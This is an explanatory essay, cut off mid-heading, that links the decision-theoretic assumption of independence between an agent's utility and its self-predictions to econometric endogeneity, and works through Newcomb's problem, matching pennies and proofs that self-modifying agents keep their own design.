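# When can an agent treat its utility as independent of predictions about its own actions?

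## Agents that predict themselves, and the economist's problem of endogeneity

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions when it is unsure of their consequences. Most of the theory treats the agent as separate from the situation it is choosing in. But some agents can reason about themselves, so they have beliefs about what they will do as well as about how good each available action would be. Some arguments about self-modifying agents assume that these two sets of beliefs are unrelated, so that an agent learns nothing about how good an action would be by learning that it will take that action. Economists have worked on a similar problem, called endogeneity, for most of a century, and their version is easier to understand first.

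### A hospital survey

Angrist and Pischke, in *The Experimental Ideal*, use the 2005 National Health Interview Survey to examine whether hospitals make people healthier. Americans in the survey reported whether they had spent a night in hospital during the past year and rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 who had been in hospital averaged 2.79, while the other 90,049 averaged 2.07. At face value, these averages suggest that hospitals make people sicker, and the samples are too large for chance to explain the gap.

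The more likely explanation is that people go to hospital because they are ill. To make this exact, Angrist and Pischke give every person two health scores, one with a hospital stay and one without. The difference between them is the effect of the hospital on that person, and nobody observes both. Comparing patients with everyone else therefore mixes the effect of hospital on the people who went with what they call selection bias, the gap in health that would have separated the two groups even if nobody had gone. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a stay improves a patient's score by 0.3. Without the stay, the patients would have averaged 3.09, a full point worse than everyone else. After a stay that helped them, the survey would still have shown them about 0.7 points sicker.

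Prior illness is a confounder because it affects both the outcome and who gets the treatment. Economists usually describe this problem as a property of the treatment variable. They write the outcome as depending on the variables in their model plus an error term, which stands for everything else that affects the outcome. Chalak and Hall, in *Endogeneity and Simultaneity*, call an explanatory variable exogenous if it is uncorrelated with the error term and endogenous if it is correlated with it. Hospital stays are endogenous in the survey because they are correlated with prior illness, which is part of the error term. In an older usage, from the Cowles Commission, the research institute that shaped econometrics in the 1940s, "exogenous" meant that a variable's value was determined outside the system of equations.

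A second case is closer to the position of an agent making a choice. Becker's *Issues of Endogeneity and Instrumental Variables in Economic Education Research* describes a 1990 study by Joshua Angrist of how serving in the Vietnam War affected men's lifetime earnings. Men who expected the army to improve their earnings were more likely to volunteer. Being a veteran was therefore a sign of what a man had expected to gain by serving, and some of the reasons for those expectations also affected his pay. This means that a comparison of veterans with other men is biased partly by the men's own opinions of their options, whereas the hospital comparison was biased by the patients' illness. Angrist avoided the problem by using the draft lottery, which assigned numbers at random.

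### An agent inside its own environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) begins with someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, which behaves like a function that takes button presses and returns pictures. A player clever enough to hold the whole game in mind can imagine each option and compare the results without ever thinking about their own mind. An embedded agent, meaning one that is part of the world it is trying to influence, has no such function to work with, because its environment includes the agent itself and the action it will take. That action cannot be exogenous in the old Cowles sense, because nothing about the agent lies outside the system. It is harder to determine whether the action can still be exogenous in the weaker sense of being uncorrelated with whatever else determines the result.

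The agent's policy is the rule that maps each possible observation to an action. An own-action claim is a statement in the agent's own language about what it does, such as "I take action a", written A = a. The utility if a, written U(a), is the utility that would result if action a went into the environment, whatever the agent actually does. The agent is uncertain about U(a) because it does not know everything about its environment. In the survey, U(a) corresponds to one of a person's two health scores, and A = a corresponds to the record of whether that person went to hospital.

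An agent can be unsure of A = a even if it is a computer program whose code and inputs determine what it will do. The definition of pi likewise determines its billionth digit, but someone who has not worked out that digit can sensibly give a probability of one in ten to its being a 7. An agent halfway through a long deliberation can be uncertain about its own decision in the same way. Standard Bayesian probability does not allow this kind of uncertainty. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, it gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code already knows its action.

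Some philosophers object that no agent can have a probability for an act while it is still deciding on it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the objection to Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi and explain why it has force if beliefs are whatever bets reveal. If an agent deciding whether to accept a gamble is offered a bet that pays out if she accepts, the bet becomes an extra prize for accepting. Her response shows which prizes she likes, but not how probable she thought it was that she would accept. Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that this only loosens the tie between probabilities and betting odds. Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words, and they illustrate this with an agent who carries a digital assistant that keeps running probabilities for the agent's own future acts. If the assistant counts as part of the agent, the agent has the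 disputed probabilities. This seems enough here, because the idealized agents discussed below have a similar structure, in which one component produces probabilities, including probabilities for actions, and another reads them and chooses.

Liu and Price also discuss James Joyce's principle that a rational agent may legitimately ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do while she is deliberating. This does not settle the matter, because an agent can ignore all evidence about whether it will take action a and still lower its estimate of U(a) on the supposition that it takes a.

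### Conditioning on one's own act

Supposing that A = a, in the probabilistic sense, means setting aside every possibility in which the agent does something else and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The conditional expectation of utility given A = a is the average utility over the remaining possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so does not study. Conditioning corrects this mistake because passing is more probable given that he studies. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* prevents the same mistake earlier, by requiring that the states in a decision table be independent of the acts, which rules out "he passes" as a state. So even elementary decision theory contains an independence assumption, though in the student's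 case it is easy to see when the assumption fails.

Conditioning on an event reflects what the event is evidence for as well as what it causes. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the next toss, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. Conditioning also fails for actions the agent is certain it won't take. If an agent must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and is certain it will take the ten, it gives taking the five a probability of zero, so the formula for any probability conditional on taking the five divides zero by zero.

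### Newcomb's problem and the theories that answer it

The two main decision theories disagree about whether an act should be favored for being evidence of a good outcome that it does not cause. The standard test is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb that Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both boxes. A reliable predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this.

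Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks actions by expected utility conditional on taking them. An agent that takes one box nearly always finds the million, and an agent that takes both nearly always finds the opaque box empty, so EDT recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they would bring about, holding fixed everything the action does not cause. This includes the prediction and the contents of the boxes, which were settled before the agent chose. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box, so CDT recommends taking both.

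Critics of CDT point out that people who take one box end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders answer that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. They are in effect objecting that the environment is unfair, and such objections matter a good deal in the theory of self-modifying agents. A fairness assumption is any condition requiring that the environment reward what the agent does, not how it decides.

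In more realistic versions of Newcomb's problem, a medical condition and a tempting behavior share a cause, or confounder, and neither causes the other. In the original version, the confounder is the agent's way of deciding, which influenced the prediction, and therefore the contents of the box, and will also produce the choice. An economist would call that choice endogenous. When the agent learns that it will take one box, its estimate of what that box is worth goes up.

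### Choosing a policy in advance

Wei Dai set out updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, for an AI that can read its own source code, receives a string of data representing all its memories and senses, and must choose an output. A UDT agent picks the response to an observation that looks best from the beliefs it held before the observation. The community reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes this as finding the best mapping from observations to actions, that is, the best policy.

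A card game from Demski and Garrabrant shows the difference this makes. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, p drops to zero and she loses nothing. But if Alice always shows low cards, a hidden card must be high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws high, and her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, p is always one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Before the draw, the second policy is better, and an agent following UDT sticks to it even after seeing a low card. This requires the earlier self to have foreseen every situation the later one might meet, and Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a realistic embedded agent could do so.

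### Probabilities for unfinished computations

An agent that assigns a probability to A = a before it has finished deciding needs a theory of uncertainty about logically determined facts. The best-known one comes from *Logical Induction* (2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, including statements about what long computations will output and about its own probabilities, and improves those probabilities over time. The paper treats probabilities as market prices. Very roughly, an algorithm is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time and risks only a finite amount can make unlimited profits against its prices. The agent's action is the output of a computation, so claims about that action get prices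 too.

According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a logical inductor can assign reasonable probabilities even to self-referential sentences. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 50% on a certain day. Any price clearly below 50% is too low because it makes the sentence true, and any price clearly above 50% is too high because it makes the sentence false. The inductor's probabilities for a sequence of such sentences converge on 50%, the only price at which a trader has no easy profit to take. The inductor also comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs.

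### Agents that could rewrite themselves

An agent made of the same stuff as its environment can alter itself or build a successor. An agent design tiles if an agent built that way does not prefer to turn itself or its successors into something else. The reference entry *Tiling Agents* presents the difficulty as one of trust, since the original agent needs to know that a long line of descendants will keep to its goals. If the agents reason purely by proof, the original must prove that whatever a successor concludes will be true. Löb's theorem makes this difficult because it limits what a logical system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. The agent could instead judge successors by expected utility, but then its beliefs about its own actions matter. If it takes its own way of choosing as evidence of bad results, it has a reason to choose in some other way.

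Alex Appel worked on this version in a 2018 post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, which listed conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility would keep choosing successors that do the same. One condition was that the environment be fair. Appel explained informally that an agent's discovery of what it will choose "shouldn't be bad news" about how well any given course of action would turn out.

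A commenter objected that the fairness condition was redundant. Appel had written utility as a function of the action sequence alone, so how the agent arrived at its actions could not matter. Appel replied with the example of an environment that contains a predictor of this particular agent's choice and penalizes whatever sequence is predicted. Utility in this environment still depends only on the actions, and a different sequence gets a different score. But the agent does not know in advance what the predictor outputs. If it learns that it will choose x, it also learns that the predictor outputs x, and the expected utility of x drops sharply.

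The commenter accepted this and restated the condition, treating utility as a random variable for each sequence of actions and assuming that this variable is "uncorrelated with certain claims about the outputs of certain policies." For a single choice, this gives the independence assumption that the expectation of U(a) does not change when the agent learns that A = a. This is weaker than full statistical independence, because learning that A = a could make U(a) more or less uncertain without changing its average.

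"Uncorrelated" is also the word Chalak and Hall use to define an exogenous variable. But neither Appel nor the commenter mentions econometrics, and the analogy is loose in one respect. The correlation between illness and hospital stays is a fact about the nearly 98,000 people in the hospital survey, whereas the agent faces a single decision, and the correlation that matters to it is in its own probabilities, between what it expects to do and what it expects to get.

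## Writing the assumption as an equation

The independence assumption relates two things the agent is unsure about: how much utility an action would bring, and whether it will take that action. We can describe both with random variables, which represent uncertain quantities. For each available action a, the random variable U(a) is the utility that action would bring. Another random variable, A, is the action the agent will take, so the utility it ends up with is U(A).

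### The same notation in statistics

Statisticians have used this notation, called potential outcomes, for about a century. Imbens, in *Nonparametric Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Under Exogeneity*, traces it to work on randomized experiments by Neyman in 1923 and Fisher in 1935, and credits Donald Rubin's papers in the 1970s with making it standard. The two health scores in the hospital survey were potential outcomes. Almost every part of Imbens's set-up has a counterpart in Appel's, though neither draws the parallel.

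| In econometrics | For an agent |
|---|---|
| W, the treatment a person receives | A, the action the agent takes |
| Y(w), the person's outcome under treatment w | U(a), the utility if a |
| Y(W), the outcome the researcher observes | U(A), the utility the agent gets |
| X, facts about the person recorded before treatment | Whatever the agent knows when it chooses |
| Probabilities from drawing people out of a population | The agent's own degrees of belief |

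Yang, Imbens and colleagues (2015) point out in *Propensity Score Matching and Subclassification in Observational Studies with Multi-level Treatments* that this notation assumes there is only one version of each treatment. For an agent, action a must therefore be the same input however the agent came to choose it. If the environment could inspect the agent's reasoning and pay more for heads chosen by a coin flip than for heads chosen by calculation, U(heads) would not have a single value. The notation therefore already excludes this kind of unfairness, and the remaining question is how much unfairness it still allows.

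It also assumes that there is a fact about what would result from each action. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* sorts versions of CDT by how much they assume is settled about acts the agent might not perform. The earliest versions, by Robert Stalnaker and by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, assume it is always settled which outcome would result. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms assumed only that the chance of each outcome is settled. There may be no fact, for instance, about how an untossed fair coin would have landed. Under this weaker assumption, U(a) can stand for the average payoff given those chances, and the algebra below stays the same.

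### The equation

For a given action a, the independence assumption is

E[U(a) | A = a] = E[U(a)].

The left-hand side is the average of U(a) supposing that A = a, and the right-hand side is its average over everything the agent considers possible. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) also write claims about the agent's own actions in the agent's own language, and they warn that these claims are easy to misread. To an outsider who already knows what the agent does, A = a looks either trivial or contradictory.

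The two sides are also the values that the two main decision theories, EDT and CDT, give to action a. If the agent takes a, it gets utility U(a), so the left-hand side is its expected utility conditional on taking a, which is EDT's value. The right-hand side averages U(a) over the agent's present uncertainty about what a would bring about, which is CDT's value, at least in Gibbard and Harper's version.

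Fusco's *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory* explains why the left-hand side contains only ordinary conditional probability. Gibbard and Harper proved that the probability of a state s given an act a equals the probability, given a, that s would result if the agent did a. Among the possibilities where the agent does a, the claim "if I did a, s would result" is true exactly when s is true, so the two claims have the same probability given a. This equality does not extend to the probability of the "would" claim before the agent learns that it does a.

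Fusco's main example comes from the philosopher Andy Egan. Mary is deciding whether to shoot a dictator. She knows of a brain lesion that causes both murderous tendencies and bad aim. She thinks she probably doesn't have it, so she is confident she would hit him if she shot. But conditional on her shooting, she probably has the lesion and would probably miss. So E[U(shoot)] is high, but E[U(shoot) | A = shoot] is low.

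Written as an equation, the independence assumption is that CDT and EDT assign the same value to an action. If the equation holds for every available action, the two theories rank the actions identically and an agent could use either.

### From the equation to a covariance

The commenter on Appel's post wrote "uncorrelated" instead of writing an equation between averages. The two come to the same thing, with one exception. Let 1{A=a} be a variable that equals 1 if the agent takes a and 0 if it doesn't. Its average is P(A=a), the probability that the agent takes a. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

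Cov(U(a), 1{A=a}) = E[U(a) × 1{A=a}] − E[U(a)] × P(A=a).

The product inside the first average equals U(a) where the agent takes a, and 0 everywhere else. Its average is therefore P(A=a) × E[U(a) | A=a]. Substituting this and taking out the common factor gives

Cov(U(a), 1{A=a}) = P(A=a) × (E[U(a) | A=a] − E[U(a)]).

If P(A=a) is positive, the covariance is zero exactly when the bracket is zero, which is the independence assumption. If the agent is certain it won't take action a, the covariance is automatically zero and the conditional average is undefined. For example, an agent that is sure it will leave the five-dollar bill on the table satisfies the covariance condition for taking it, however badly it misjudges what would happen if it did.

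Because of the factor P(A=a), the covariance can also be small even when the bracket is large, if the action is unlikely. In the hospital survey, with the invented figure used earlier, patients would have averaged 3.09 without their stay, about 0.94 above the no-hospital average of about 2.15 for the whole sample. But patients were only 8% of the sample, so the covariance between the no-hospital score and being a patient is just 0.075. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, uses a closely related identity for surveys, in which the error of a sample average depends on the correlation between people's answers and whether the survey recorded them. Being recorded by the survey corresponds to the agent taking action a.

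### Matching pennies against a perfect predictor

The simplest case in which the equation fails is a game that Appel used. The agent and a predictor each name heads or tails. The agent wins 1 if their answers differ and 0 if they match. The predictor is perfect, so the answers always match.

Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of its two actions, and therefore to each of the predictor's two calls. U(heads) is 1 if the predictor calls tails and 0 if it calls heads, so E[U(heads)] = 1/2. If the agent plays heads, the predictor has called heads too, so E[U(heads) | A = heads] = 0. The covariance is 1/2 × (0 − 1/2) = −1/4, the lowest possible value for a utility between 0 and 1.

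An agent following CDT ends up at the probability of 1/2. If it thinks it will play heads with probability p, it values heads at 1 − p and tails at p, so it chooses whichever side it less expects to choose. Abram Demski (2018) describes this behavior in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, with both values converging to 1/2. The agent keeps expecting 1/2 and receiving 0 for as long as it plays.

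So far CDT and EDT do equally badly, because every move earns 0. The difference shows when Demski adds the option of not playing, which pays 1/4 for certain. An agent following CDT compares 1/2 with 1/4, plays, and gets nothing. One following EDT compares 0 with 1/4 and stays out. (Demski's post has the EDT agent pursuing the "illusory" 1/2, but this is evidently a slip for CDT, since a few lines earlier the EDT agent values each side at 0.)

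Demski thinks the game is better described as one in which the agent is wrong about what its actions would bring about. If the other player can see the move, the agent will get 0 however it moves, so U(heads) should be 0 with certainty. A comment on *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* argues similarly that an ideal reinforcement learner, which learns from the rewards that follow its actions, would come to believe that its move causes the predictor's reply. On either account U(heads) is constant, so its covariance with anything is zero and the equation holds. The assumption can therefore be true or false of the same game, depending on what one holds fixed when substituting a different action. Letting the call vary with the move is natural if the other player watches the move, but harder to defend if the call came first, which is the case where CDT and EDT disagree. The calculations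 here keep the call fixed.

### Newcomb's problem in numbers

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction does come before the choice, and utility's dependence on the prediction can favor an action as well as count against it. In this example, the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 or nothing, and the transparent box holds $1,000. Utility is measured in dollars, and the agent again gives each choice a probability of 1/2.

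The opaque box is then full with probability 1/2 × 0.99 + 1/2 × 0.01 = 1/2. Using this unconditional probability, the expected value is $500,000 for taking that box alone and $501,000 for taking both. The probability that the box is full is 0.99 given that the agent takes one box and 0.01 given that it takes both.

| | E[U(a)] | E[U(a) given A = a] | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | +$245,000 |
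| Take both boxes | $501,000 | $11,000 | −$245,000 |

An agent following CDT uses the first column and prefers taking both boxes by $1,000, while an agent following EDT uses the second and prefers taking one box by $979,000. The equation fails for both actions, since the value in the second column is higher than the first for taking one box and lower for taking both.

The first column also depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to take one box. If the agent put that probability at 0.9, the opaque box would be full with probability 0.892, and the unconditional expected value of taking it alone would be $892,000. The second column would not change, because the predictor's accuracy determines it.

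### How much independence economists ask for

Economists usually assume more than equal averages. What Imbens calls unconfoundedness requires that, among people with the same recorded facts X, the treatment is statistically independent of the potential outcomes taken together. Learning which treatment a person received must not change the joint probability distribution of those outcomes, including their spread and how they relate to one another.

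Yang and colleagues use weak unconfoundedness, a version of the assumption that is closer in form to the agent's problem. This version, which Imbens introduced in 2000, requires only that each potential outcome Y(w) be independent of whether the person received treatment w. Receiving w may still be informative about what another treatment would have done for them. This is enough for estimating average effects, because researchers can estimate the average of Y(w) for each treatment separately and then compare the averages. Similarly, an agent valuing action a needs to know how U(a) relates to A = a, but can ignore what A = a implies about U(b).

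Econometrics reaches the same equation when it replaces full independence with a condition on averages. *Testing the identification of causal effects in observational data* (2022) gives it as E[Y(d) | D = d, X] = E[Y(d) | X], where D is the treatment. The agent's version has no X because the agent's probabilities already take account of what it knows. Imbens's statement of mean independence is slightly stronger when there are three or more options, because it requires the average of Y(w) to stay the same whichever treatment one learns about. The agent's independence assumption would still hold for action a if learning A = b raised the expected value of U(a) and learning A = c lowered it by enough to compensate.

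An agent that maximizes expected utility needs only the averages to be equal. Suppose a perfect predictor puts $50 in a box if it predicts that the agent will take the box, and otherwise tosses a coin to decide between putting in $100 and nothing. The box's contents are not independent of the agent's action, since learning that the agent will take the box tells you that it contains $50. But the average is $50 either way, so an agent that cares only about average dollars can ignore the predictor.

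Economists disagree about whether this weaker condition is worth assuming on its own. *Choosing Exogeneity Assumptions in Potential Outcome Models* (Masten and Poirier, 2022) reports that Heckman, Ichimura and Todd defended mean independence in 1998, arguing that full independence is a far stronger assumption. Imbens agrees that it is stronger but thinks a convincing case for mean independence almost always supports full independence too. His reason is that averages can be equal for wages but not for the logarithm of wages. Whether the equation holds for the box also depends on the scale. If the agent's utility is the square root of its winnings, the box is worth 7.07 given that the agent takes it and 5 given that it doesn't, so the equation fails.

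The objection is weaker for an agent than for an economist. An economist may have no strong reason to study wages instead of their logarithms, but an agent's utility scale is fixed except for its zero point and unit, and changing either leaves the equation true. The objection still means that we can't check the equation in dollars and assume it also holds for utility.

Masten and Poirier prefer to compare the conditions by the kind of selection each allows. They show that, for a treatment people either get or don't, mean independence can hold without full independence only if the probability of treatment both rises and falls as the potential outcome increases. The box example fits this pattern, since the agent never takes the box when it is empty, always takes it when it holds $50, and never takes it when it holds $100. The covariance identity shows why such a pattern is necessary. If the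 probability of taking an action only rose with its utility, the covariance would be positive instead of zero. A predictor that just rewards or punishes the act it predicts produces a one-way relationship, so the distinction between the two conditions doesn't help there.

A more basic worry is that choosers who pursue their own interests will not choose independently of the outcomes. Imbens answers it with the example of firms deciding whether to adopt a new technology. Each firm knows its own costs but cannot foresee things like the weather. If costs differ between firms but are unrelated to those unforeseen influences on production, then adoption is independent of what each firm would produce with and without the technology. The argument doesn't work for profit, because costs affect both profit and the decision.

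An agent has some advantages over the economist studying those firms. It knows its own reasons, so they belong with X and cannot create a correlation in its beliefs. But it doesn't know how the rest of its deliberation will end. This is harmless unless something else in the environment depends on the same unfinished computation, as a good prediction of the agent does.

### "Whatever I do" and the action taken

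*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* has another condition that is easy to confuse with this one. It concerns the expected utility of "I take an action", when the agent doesn't yet know which, and requires it to equal the expected utility of the specific action that the agent goes on to take. Appel calls these abstract and concrete expected utility. For a single choice in which the agent in fact takes a, the condition is

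E[U(A)] = E[U(a) | A = a].

The left-hand side now contains U(A), the utility the agent will really get, where the independence assumption has U(a). The law of total expectation, which builds an overall average out of the averages for separate cases, gives

E[U(A)] = the sum, over every action b, of P(A=b) × E[U(b) | A=b].

Abstract expected utility is therefore a weighted average of EDT's values for the actions the agent might take. It equals the value for a if the agent is certain that it will take a, or if every action with a positive probability has the same conditional value. The two can also be equal by coincidence, when better actions balance worse ones, and Demski mentions a possibility of this sort as an exotic way to meet a related condition. But if the agent follows EDT, a has the highest conditional value available, so giving any weight to lower-valued actions brings the average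 below the value for a. For an EDT agent, the two are therefore equal only if it is certain of taking a or if all the actions it might take are tied.

Neither condition implies the other. In matching pennies, an EDT agent values heads, tails and "whatever I do" at 0, so abstract and concrete expected utility agree even though the independence assumption fails badly. A CDT agent values each side at 1/2 but "whatever I do" at 0, and Appel counts this mismatch as a spectacular failure of CDT.

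In the opposite case, an agent chooses between a job worth 10 and a job worth 4, with no predictor. Halfway through deliberating, it might give each job a probability of 1/2. It would learn nothing about either job by learning its choice, so the independence assumption holds. But it values "whatever I do" at 7, while the job it is going to take is worth 10. In the Newcomb example, both conditions fail. Abstract expected utility is $500,500, the average of $990,000 and $11,000, and neither action is worth that.

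### Does the notation guarantee fairness?

Writing utility as a function of actions rules out some of the ways an environment can be unfair. The commenter on Appel's post thought it ruled out all of them until Appel pointed out that the environment might contain a predictor of this particular agent.

A predictor can affect the utility function through the function's definition without being one of its inputs. For matching pennies, the function might be defined to run program P, then return 0 if the input matches P's output and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose P is an exact copy of the agent, and the copy outputs heads. The function is then a table with two entries, U(heads) = 0 and U(tails) = 1. This looks like an ordinary game in which tails is the better choice, and most agents could get 1 by choosing it. But the agent that P copies always gets 0, because its output matches P's.

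That agent also cannot see the table before it decides. If it did, it would play tails. P, being a copy, would also output tails, and the table would be wrong. The agent can have only the definition beforehand, which leaves it unsure of U(heads). The commenter's revised reading allows for this uncertainty by treating utility as a random variable. So the original objection holds only for an agent that knows every payoff, because each U(a) is then a constant and constants have zero covariance with everything. For an agent that has to estimate the payoffs, Appel's condition is a restriction.

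The example also shows that whether the independence assumption holds depends on both the agent and the environment. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it can walk another way, and unfair to punish it for being written in C++ instead of Python. The pennies predictor falls between these cases because it punishes only actions, but it punishes whichever action a particular way of deciding produces. An agent that decides differently could face the same predictor and learn nothing about P from its own choice, so the equation would hold. Appel's condition therefore requires the equation to hold for every action that any policy under comparison would select, because the agent will use those values to decide whether to hand control to a different policy.

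## What the assumption does in proofs that an agent will keep its own design

A proof that a design tiles has to compare a future in which the agent goes on making its own choices with one in which it has handed them to something else. An agent that ranks its options by conditioning on them already has an expected utility for taking action a itself. It also needs one for something else taking a, and the independence assumption lets it use the same number for both. Demski and colleagues want such proofs because safeguards in an AI system are of little use if the system has a motive to remove them. The results below all concern idealized agents and are presented as preliminary sketches.

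### A logical inductor that comes to trust its own choices

Sam Eisenstat proved a tiling result for an agent built on a logical inductor, and Appel wrote it up in 2018 with a list of obstacles to improving it. The agent chooses action 0 or 1 at every turn, forever. A utility function scores the whole infinite sequence of actions, and a long enough initial run of actions determines the score to any desired precision. Each turn, the inductor estimates the scores of two sequences that differ only in the current action, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Both contain the actions the agent has already taken and the ones it will actually take later. The agent takes the action with the higher estimate. Late choices barely affect the score, which would make the theorem trivially true, so Eisenstat rescales utility every turn to keep the current choice important.

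The rival in this theorem is any efficient algorithm that outputs actions without input from the environment or the inductor's prices. The theorem shows that any advantage the agent sees in letting the rival choose for some fixed number of steps shrinks toward zero in the long run.

For a single step the proof is short. Let a be the action the agent is going to take and b the action the rival would take. Then, at least in the limit,

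E[U(A)] = E[U(a)] ≥ E[U(b)].

The inequality holds because the agent takes whichever action has the higher estimate. The equality is the theorem's starting assumption. The result extends by induction to longer stretches of control by the rival. The agent reasons that once the rival has made k choices, the agent's later self would choose at least as well as the rival at the next step, so the agent would do no worse by taking back control then.

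The starting assumption combines two conditions from the last section. The first is that abstract and concrete expected utility match, E[U(A)] = E[U(a) | A = a], and the second is the independence assumption. If both hold for the action the agent takes, Eisenstat's equality follows. The equality fails in matching pennies against a perfect predictor.

Newcomb's problem doesn't break it in the same way. Because the utility function takes actions as inputs, the agent can calculate what any other action would have scored with the prediction held fixed. Appel expects the agent to learn to take both boxes. Once it is nearly sure that it will take both, supposing that it will changes almost nothing. But Demski and colleagues count Newcomb's problem as a case where CDT fails to tile, since a CDT agent that could rewrite itself before the prediction would want to become an agent that takes one box.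 Eisenstat's set-up excludes this possibility, because the prediction is part of a fixed formula that no rewrite can alter. Appel accepts that the set-up assumes away most of the interesting problems in decision theory.

The starting assumption can also fail without any predictor. The induction requires the equality to hold after every possible run of recent actions, including runs the agent would never choose. A run of ten actions requires 1,024 separate equalities. Appel describes this as assuming some off-policy competence, meaning that the agent can judge situations its own behavior would not lead to. A logical inductor that never experiments values its usual actions well but is bad at valuing actions it never takes, because it gets no data to correct its mistakes about them. Appel thinks this difficulty is especially serious for an agent considering rewriting its own code, which seems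 right because few agents would have past rewrites to learn from.

The number of steps also cannot grow with time. Appel compares the agent to a swimmer facing a distant island that keeps receding. The swimmer may be sure that swimming steadily would reach the island, but still stay on the beach for fear of giving up along the way. To trust itself over a long period, the agent needs a great deal of trust at every step, and the number of steps keeps rising.

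### Appel's argument for agents that maximize expected utility

In Appel's own argument, the agent conditions on its actions, as EDT does. At each step, every policy outputs an action and the policy that will be in charge next. A maximizer estimates the utility of every available pair, supposing that it takes the action in that pair, and outputs the pair with the highest estimate. It keeps its design if the next policy it outputs is also a maximizer.

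Suppose today's maximizer is deciding whether to leave tomorrow's choice to another maximizer or to a rival policy R. Appel works out how tomorrow's maximizer would evaluate R, and then gives today's maximizer a reason to agree. Let a be the action tomorrow's maximizer will take and r the action R would take. If we ignore everything after tomorrow, the estimates made by tomorrow's maximizer are related as follows.

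| Step | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| E[U(A)] = E[U(a) given A = a] | "I take an action" is worth the same as the action taken |
| ≥ E[U(r) given A = r] | The maximizer takes the best action, and r is one of its options |
| = E[U(r)] | The independence assumption |
| = E[U(R's action)] | The maximizer has computed that R would take r |

The agent concludes that leaving a maximizer in charge is at least as good as handing control to R. Without the independence assumption, it would have shown only that it would gain nothing by taking r itself, and R might still do better by taking r.

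The proof only needs E[U(r) | A = r] to be at least as high as E[U(r)], not equal to it, because the other steps only have to establish "at least as good as" comparisons. It therefore fails only if the agent regards its own choice of r as bad news about U(r). The assumption also has to hold for the action the rival would take, which the maximizer may almost never take.

Newcomb's problem shows how bad news can lead an agent to give up its design. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time about what the maximizer would do if it stayed in charge, and the prediction stays the same if R chooses instead. The maximizer is nearly certain to take one box, so it expects about $990,000. If it supposes that it takes both, it expects only $11,000. But the predictor studied the maximizer, not R, so the opaque box is still 99% likely to be full if R takes both boxes, and R can expect about $991,000.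 The maximizer therefore gains about $1,000 by handing over the choice. This isn't a mistake, because its design does cost it that much in this environment.

Even in a fair environment, an agent may want to hand over control to a policy that has information it lacks. Appel's example is an environment that rewards the agent for doing the "hamster dance". The environment is fair because only the movements count. The agent is fairly sure that it remembers the steps, and another policy has them exactly right. Suppose the agent thinks the next step is 60% likely to be raising the left arm and 40% likely to be raising the right. If a correct step earns a reward of 1, the two movements have expected rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, but letting the other policy choose the movement has an expected reward of 1. If the agent could compute that policy's next move, it could make the move itself and keep its own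 design.

Appel therefore assumes that by tomorrow the agent will have computed the move of every rival it is considering today and will have each rival's chosen successor among its options. This requirement is demanding, and it means that the agent has a proof of its superiority only over policies it can predict one step ahead.

The estimates in the table are tomorrow's, and the decision about R is today's. To connect them, Appel assumes a kind of conditional self-trust, that for a supposition φ,

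E_today[E_tomorrow[U] | φ] = E_today[U | φ].

The equality means that if today's agent supposes φ, it gets the same number whether it forecasts tomorrow's estimate or makes the estimate itself. Appel acknowledges that this is false in general. For example, suppose you win a prize of 1 if a coin landed heads, and the result is sealed in an envelope that will still be closed tomorrow. Supposing the coin landed heads, you estimate your chance of winning as 1, but you expect to estimate it as one half tomorrow. The equality holds only if tomorrow's agent knows whether φ is true.

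In the proof, φ is "I take action x today", which tomorrow's agent will have observed. Appel found this restricted version extremely plausible but didn't know whether logical inductors satisfy it. Later, in the comments on the post, Appel reported being less confident that conditional self-trust holds for every kind of supposition.

If all the assumptions hold at every step, and the agent breaks ties in favor of its own design, then a maximizer will keep choosing maximizers forever. Appel was still dissatisfied with the result because the proof relies on exact equalities, which a logical inductor reaches only in the limit, and because its comparison of a with r fails if the agent sometimes explores at random. But the proof uses only one step of lookahead, so Appel hoped that small errors would not build up as they do in Eisenstat's induction.

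### Judging a policy by its outward behavior

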